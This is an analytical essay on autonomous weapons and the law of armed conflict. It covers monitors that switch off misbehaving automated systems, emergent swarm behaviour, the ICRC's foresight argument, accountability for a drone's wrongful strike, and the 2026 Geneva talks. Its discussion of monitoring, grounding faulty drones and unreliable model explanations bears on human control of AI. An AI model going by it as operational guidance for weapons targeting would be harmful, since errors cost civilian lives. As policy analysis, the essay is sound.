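Suppose eight missiles are 40 seconds away from a base, and an automatic battery has a 90% chance of stopping each one. If the battery keeps working, an average of 0.8 missiles will get through. But if a monitor detects unusual behaviour and switches the battery off, and the crew needs 30 seconds to understand the alarm and switch the battery back on, most or all of the eight may hit the base. The unusual behaviour may have been just the battery's response to an unusually large attack.

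The right response therefore depends on the situation as well as on the alarm. If nothing is approaching, switching the battery off carries little risk and may save a friendly aircraft. During an attack, the crew would need much stronger evidence of a fault before doing so. The commander can set different thresholds in advance, but the software then has to assess whether an attack is under way, and the fault may be in that assessment.

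Headquarters can make it safer to stop the drones on the supply road by preparing a replacement. If a monitor grounds the drones at 05:50, the convoy could wait in a protected place until an infantry patrol has checked the road. Waiting may be a poor option if the convoy is carrying urgent medical supplies, or if it is already on the road when the alarm comes.

A narrower intervention is sometimes better than a complete stop. The software could block fire at one suspicious target while the battery continues to engage the others. Another option is to require a person's approval for every target except ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to decide. That rule would probably not have saved either of the allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, because a crew made the decision to fire on the Tornado, and the false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 looked like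 a ballistic missile.

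## How much unpredictability a commander may accept

Tests and monitors will miss some departures, so a commander has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Humanitarian organisations argue that the law of armed conflict already makes that risk unacceptable for some weapons, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't make the judgments the law requires before an attack.

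### The argument from foresight

The most detailed version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. In a legal paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) points out that the person who activates one does not choose what it will strike and probably won't know when or where. Applied to emergent behaviour, the argument runs as follows:

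1. Before an attack, a commander must foresee its effects well enough to judge whether it is lawful.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgment at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out.
3. Nobody can foresee emergent behaviour in detail.
4. Commanders should therefore not use weapons that are prone to it.

The need for foresight comes from the duties of distinction (sparing civilians), proportionality (avoiding excessive civilian harm) and precaution. Under the duty of distinction, the officer who activates the six drones at 22:00 has to be confident that any vehicle they attack at 03:00 will be a lawful target at that moment. A lorry that carries gunmen in the evening may carry vegetables by morning. Proportionality depends on where and when the strike happens. Destroying a truck on an empty road may harm no bystanders, but the same strike beside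 a bus could kill thirty. Precautions such as cancelling an attack are difficult if nobody knows that a strike is coming.

The treaties on these duties do not mention predictability as a separate requirement, but nobody can weigh collateral damage without some ability to foresee it. At UN talks in Geneva, a delegate speaking for Utrecht University and an Asia-Pacific law institute called predictability an "implicit operational necessity", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

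Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated, much as several rules on landmines apply from the moment soldiers lay them. If the attack began only when a drone selected a truck as its target, no human would be making the legal judgment.

The ICRC also discusses emergent behaviour in swarms. It notes that people can describe a complex swarm's performance only with probabilities, and doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects well enough. It concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would "likely be indiscriminate by nature". Using a weapon whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain would be "tantamount to blind firing".

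Human Rights Watch (2026) takes a similar position. In September it urged the negotiators in Geneva to keep provisions requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also wanted the word "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control".

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest.

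### How much foresight is enough?

A gunner can't foresee exactly where each shell will land but knows how the shells will scatter. If half of a howitzer's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point and nearly all within 200 metres, the gunner can keep the whole pattern away from a village. The proportionality rule concerns the harm that "may be expected", so it requires a forecast, not certainty. The same standard could apply to drones. If Trusilo is right that a swarm can be reliable even when its members are not, a commander may be able to foresee the swarm's effect without foreseeing any one drone's route.

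The comparison works only if the pattern is stable. Gunners have fired the same type of shell thousands of times, and an enemy can do little to change where it lands. The drones' error rate could jump if the enemy jams a link. The ICRC stresses that the probabilities for a swarm hold only in the surroundings that its testers anticipated. It also treats each engagement as a separate attack, so twenty lawful strikes don't excuse one on a vehicle that there was no good reason to attack.

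Commanders know the accuracy of any weapon only as a probability, so the ICRC moves rather quickly from "known only as probabilities" to "indiscriminate". It matters more whether the tests covered conditions like those the commander faces, and two swarms with equally complicated behaviour may differ in this respect.

The argument is also more convincing about effects than about behaviour. Drones that drift towards a windward ridge to save power behave in a way nobody foresaw, but they harm no one. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft treaty provision that makes this distinction and would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This prohibition is narrower than a ban on weapons with emergent behaviour, and easier to defend.

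A broader reply is that such weapons may protect civilians better than the alternatives. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, stressed that the technology can help forces comply with the law. If the only other way to protect the convoy were to shell the woods beside the road, the drones might well be the safer choice for civilians, even with an error rate nobody could fully explain. If an infantry patrol could protect the convoy, the drones might be the worse choice. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose a weapon that allows a person to intervene before the strike, if one is available and would reduce civilian harm.

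### Limits on place, time and target

A commander can also make up for poor foresight by restricting what the weapon can do. The ICRC accepts this and recommends limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use.

Suppose 190 unarmed vehicles use the supply road on an ordinary night. In tests, the drones' software wrongly rated one unarmed vehicle in 200 above the 90% threshold. The drones also have a fault that the tests missed, such as counting one sighting three times, which raises the error rate to one in 20. The commander can leave the road open or ask the police to close it to civilians. If the police close it, four unarmed vehicles still use it that night.

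| | Road open (190 unarmed vehicles) | Road closed (4 unarmed vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful targets expected from the tests | about 1 a night | 1 in 50 nights |
| Wrongful targets with the unforeseen fault | 9 or 10 a night | 1 in 5 nights |

Closing the road greatly reduces the harm, even though it doesn't help anyone foresee the fault. The commander could go further and load only two missiles across the whole swarm, so that the drones could fire at most twice, however they interacted.

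Such limits have drawbacks. Closing the road may keep patients from the clinic, and a family fleeing at night may not know it is closed. Two missiles won't stop three armed trucks. The limits also have to be followed, and a commander under pressure may extend the hours or reopen the road without repeating the calculation.

The ICRC's limit on targets would rule out the drones' order. It wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A truck, by contrast, is a lawful target only while fighters are using it. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for converted utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. However, many armed groups fight from pickups and have no tanks, so armies facing them would lose most of the benefit of autonomous weapons. Earlier drafts of the treaty text included this limit,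 but the version that governments discussed in August 2026 did not.

### Soldiers make unforeseen mistakes too

No commander can foresee everything a platoon will do. Frightened soldiers misjudge distances, misunderstand orders and shoot the wrong people, yet nobody considers infantry an indiscriminate weapon. If armies accept this much unpredictability from soldiers, a supporter of autonomous weapons can ask why machines should have to be more predictable.

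One reason a commander may accept more unpredictability from soldiers than from drones is that soldiers continue to make legal judgments after receiving an order. A gunner who sees children in a targeted pickup has a duty to hold fire and can refuse an order to shoot, so the commander doesn't need to foresee every situation. A drone has no such duty, and it can respond to the children only if its software detects them and someone has designed it to hold fire when it does.

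Investigators can also ask a gunner why she fired and compare her account with what others saw. She may lie or misremember, but a drone's classifier outputs only a score, and a language model's explanation may not reflect what caused its output. However, engineers can rerun an AI system on the same night's inputs with one report removed, which nobody can do with a platoon.

Soldiers have a reason to be careful because they can be punished, but threatening to scrap a drone does not deter its software. Fines or lost contracts may make the manufacturer more careful, but they usually come long after a strike.

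A machine's mistake is also more likely than a person's to be repeated across a whole force. Suppose an army has 100 gunners, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrongful shot on a given night. They will average one wrongful shot a night, and fewer than one night in 200 will have five or more. Now suppose 100 drones share a classifier that fails on about one night in 100, and that every drone then fires one wrongful shot. The average is still one a night, but all 100 shots come on the same night, and a commander may learn nothing about the fault from the error-free nights before it.

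Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Engineers can repair the classifier once and install the new version on all 100 drones, while retraining 100 gunners takes weeks and some will forget what they learned. The advantage depends on someone noticing the first error and grounding the other 99 drones before they repeat it.

The comparison with soldiers shows that commanders may accept some unpredictability, but not that a machine with a soldier's average error rate is as acceptable as the soldier, because the machine's errors may all occur on the same night.

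### Unpredictable to whom?

Military planners sometimes want unpredictability. If drones patrolling a road passed each bend at the same minute every night, gunmen could wait for a gap between passes. Adversaries can also exploit predictable rules to manipulate a system, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

A commander can confuse the enemy and still be able to predict what the drones will do. For example, the drones can choose their patrol times with a random-number program that starts from a secret number. Headquarters has the number and can calculate the whole night's schedule in advance, while the enemy sees only irregular flights. This does not require any randomness in the rules on when to fire.

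This works less well for tactics that a swarm has learned for itself, because the commander has no secret number from which to calculate them. Testers can run copies of the swarm, but its behaviour in the operation will depend on what the enemy does. The commander therefore has to weigh the military benefit of surprise against the loss of foresight. Surprise can justify unforeseen routes much more easily than unforeseen targets.

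### Who answers for an unforeseen strike

Suppose a fault nobody foresaw makes the drones count one photograph of a tarpaulin three times and destroy a farmer's pickup, killing the driver. Several people and institutions could be responsible, under different rules.

The operator is the least likely to face punishment. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an operator who followed the manual and believed the pickup was armed had no such intention. An operator who ignored an on-screen warning might still face discipline for negligence under national military law.

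Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be responsible for crimes by their forces if they knew or "should have known" that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States, Russia and China are not parties to the statute. The rule also fits the drones poorly, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. A prosecutor would probably have to charge the commander directly for the decision to launch. That would require proof of intent or, in some courts, recklessness, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the Galić case. A commander who had good test results and no warning of the fault probably would not have committed a crime or been careless.

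The developer is further from the strike but may know more about the software than anyone else. At the Geneva talks, a lawyer from IHLYI urged states to consider the individual responsibility of people who design, program and test such weapons. Criminal charges against developers would be hard to prove without evidence that they knew what would happen.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some civil claims over design defects. The contractor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor passed on any dangers it knew of that the government did not. A drone maker that had seen the triple count in its own tests and did not report it would not be protected. A contractor might also struggle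 to show that anyone had precisely specified the behaviour of a trained neural network.

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty. But the state can reply that no violation occurred, because the legality of an attack depends on what the commander could reasonably have known at the time. The farmer's family might then receive a voluntary payment or nothing. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that Human Rights Watch has warned about such gaps in accountability. These gaps also occur after honest mistakes by soldiers, but they could become more common if machines make more of the decisions.

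The ICRC's argument would narrow the gap by placing the fault earlier, in the decision to activate the drones. If a commander argues that nobody could have foreseen what the drones would do, a lawyer can ask why it was lawful to activate them. The defence is reasonable if the drones were well understood and failed in one unusual way, but if nobody understood them well enough to say which vehicles they might attack, it comes close to admitting that activating them was unlawful.

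Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the statement in the Geneva draft text that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This rules out holding a drone accountable but doesn't settle which people should be accountable for what it does.

### What the first incident changes

On Tuesday morning the commander knows that the drones have destroyed a farmer's pickup. By noon, engineers have found the triple count. If the commander sends the same drones out that night, with the same software and on the same open road, he or she can no longer claim that a second strike of this kind was unforeseeable.

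The incident is also a reason to doubt the tests. Suppose the drones completed 3,000 simulated nights without a breach, which suggested a breach rate below 1 in 1,000 nights, but the wrongful strike came within their first 20 real nights. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a breach within 20 nights would be only about 2%. The simulator probably left out something important, so the commander should trust its other results less too.

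How much a commander can foresee after an incident depends on how one describes it. A useful description names the mechanism, such as that drones that relay one another's reports may count a single sighting several times. "The drones may attack a blue pickup carrying tent poles" is too narrow, since the next victim may drive a white van. "Drones sometimes do surprising things" would make every later accident foreseeable and every commander negligent. Until engineers fix the repeated counting, the commander could require an officer's approval for each shot or keep the drones unarmed.

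Other commanders who use the same drones may not hear about the strike for weeks. Whether they "should have known" depends partly on how their army shares such reports. If an army kept incidents quiet, its junior commanders might escape blame, but the fault would then lie with whoever withheld the information. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, as tests had already shown that their software misclassified tracks. The delegate from Utrecht University proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, so they can review how their weapons functioned. Investigators would need such records to identify a triple count.

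A repair also changes what the commander can foresee. Labelling each sighting should remove the triple count, but the new software may interact with the radios or the patrol rules in ways nobody has yet seen. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, a state has to review a weapon again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets.

### What states decided in November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict landmines and ban blinding lasers, among other things. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group, organised the discussions around a "rolling text" of possible treaty elements (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

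Governments disagreed in the group's final session, which ended on 4 September 2026, about whether the text should require weapons to be "predictable" or only "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable.

| Position in the session | Governments |
|---|---|
| Support for the draft requirement without a qualifier | Mexico, Panama, Peru, Spain, Ukraine |
| Support for adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" | Australia, France, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom |
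| Questions about what standard would apply | United Arab Emirates |

Ukraine, which is testing autonomous drones, called the predictability requirement common sense, saying that any responsible commander wants a predictable weapon. Australia argued that a weapon needs to be predictable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects lawful.

Requiring only adequate predictability is realistic, because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but states would still have to agree on what is adequate. One government might accept a wrongful strike on one night in 100, while another might accept no more than one in 10,000, and both could call their drones adequately predictable. Article 36 (2016), a British disarmament group, had already listed predictable technology as an element of human control, but conceded that such a list does not settle how much control is sufficient.

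Removing the word might have changed less than it seems because, as the Utrecht delegate pointed out, the draft separately prohibited using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated, which amounts to requiring predictability. Türkiye opposed reading new duties into the text. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

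The chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus, according to the United Nations (2026). Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November after overnight negotiations. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty and postponed the decision on whether the instrument would be binding.

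According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all of them as supporters, though Jurist describes them as supporting or open to negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough.

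Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, commanders have the same duties as before the conference, and their governments still disagree about how much foresight those duties require.

The consensus rule would also let a single government block a binding protocol in 2028. Even if a protocol passed, it might not cover the agentic command system at headquarters. The GGE on LAWS *Rolling text* (2025) describes autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, so a system that only proposes targets would probably fall outside that description, even if an officer approves every proposal.
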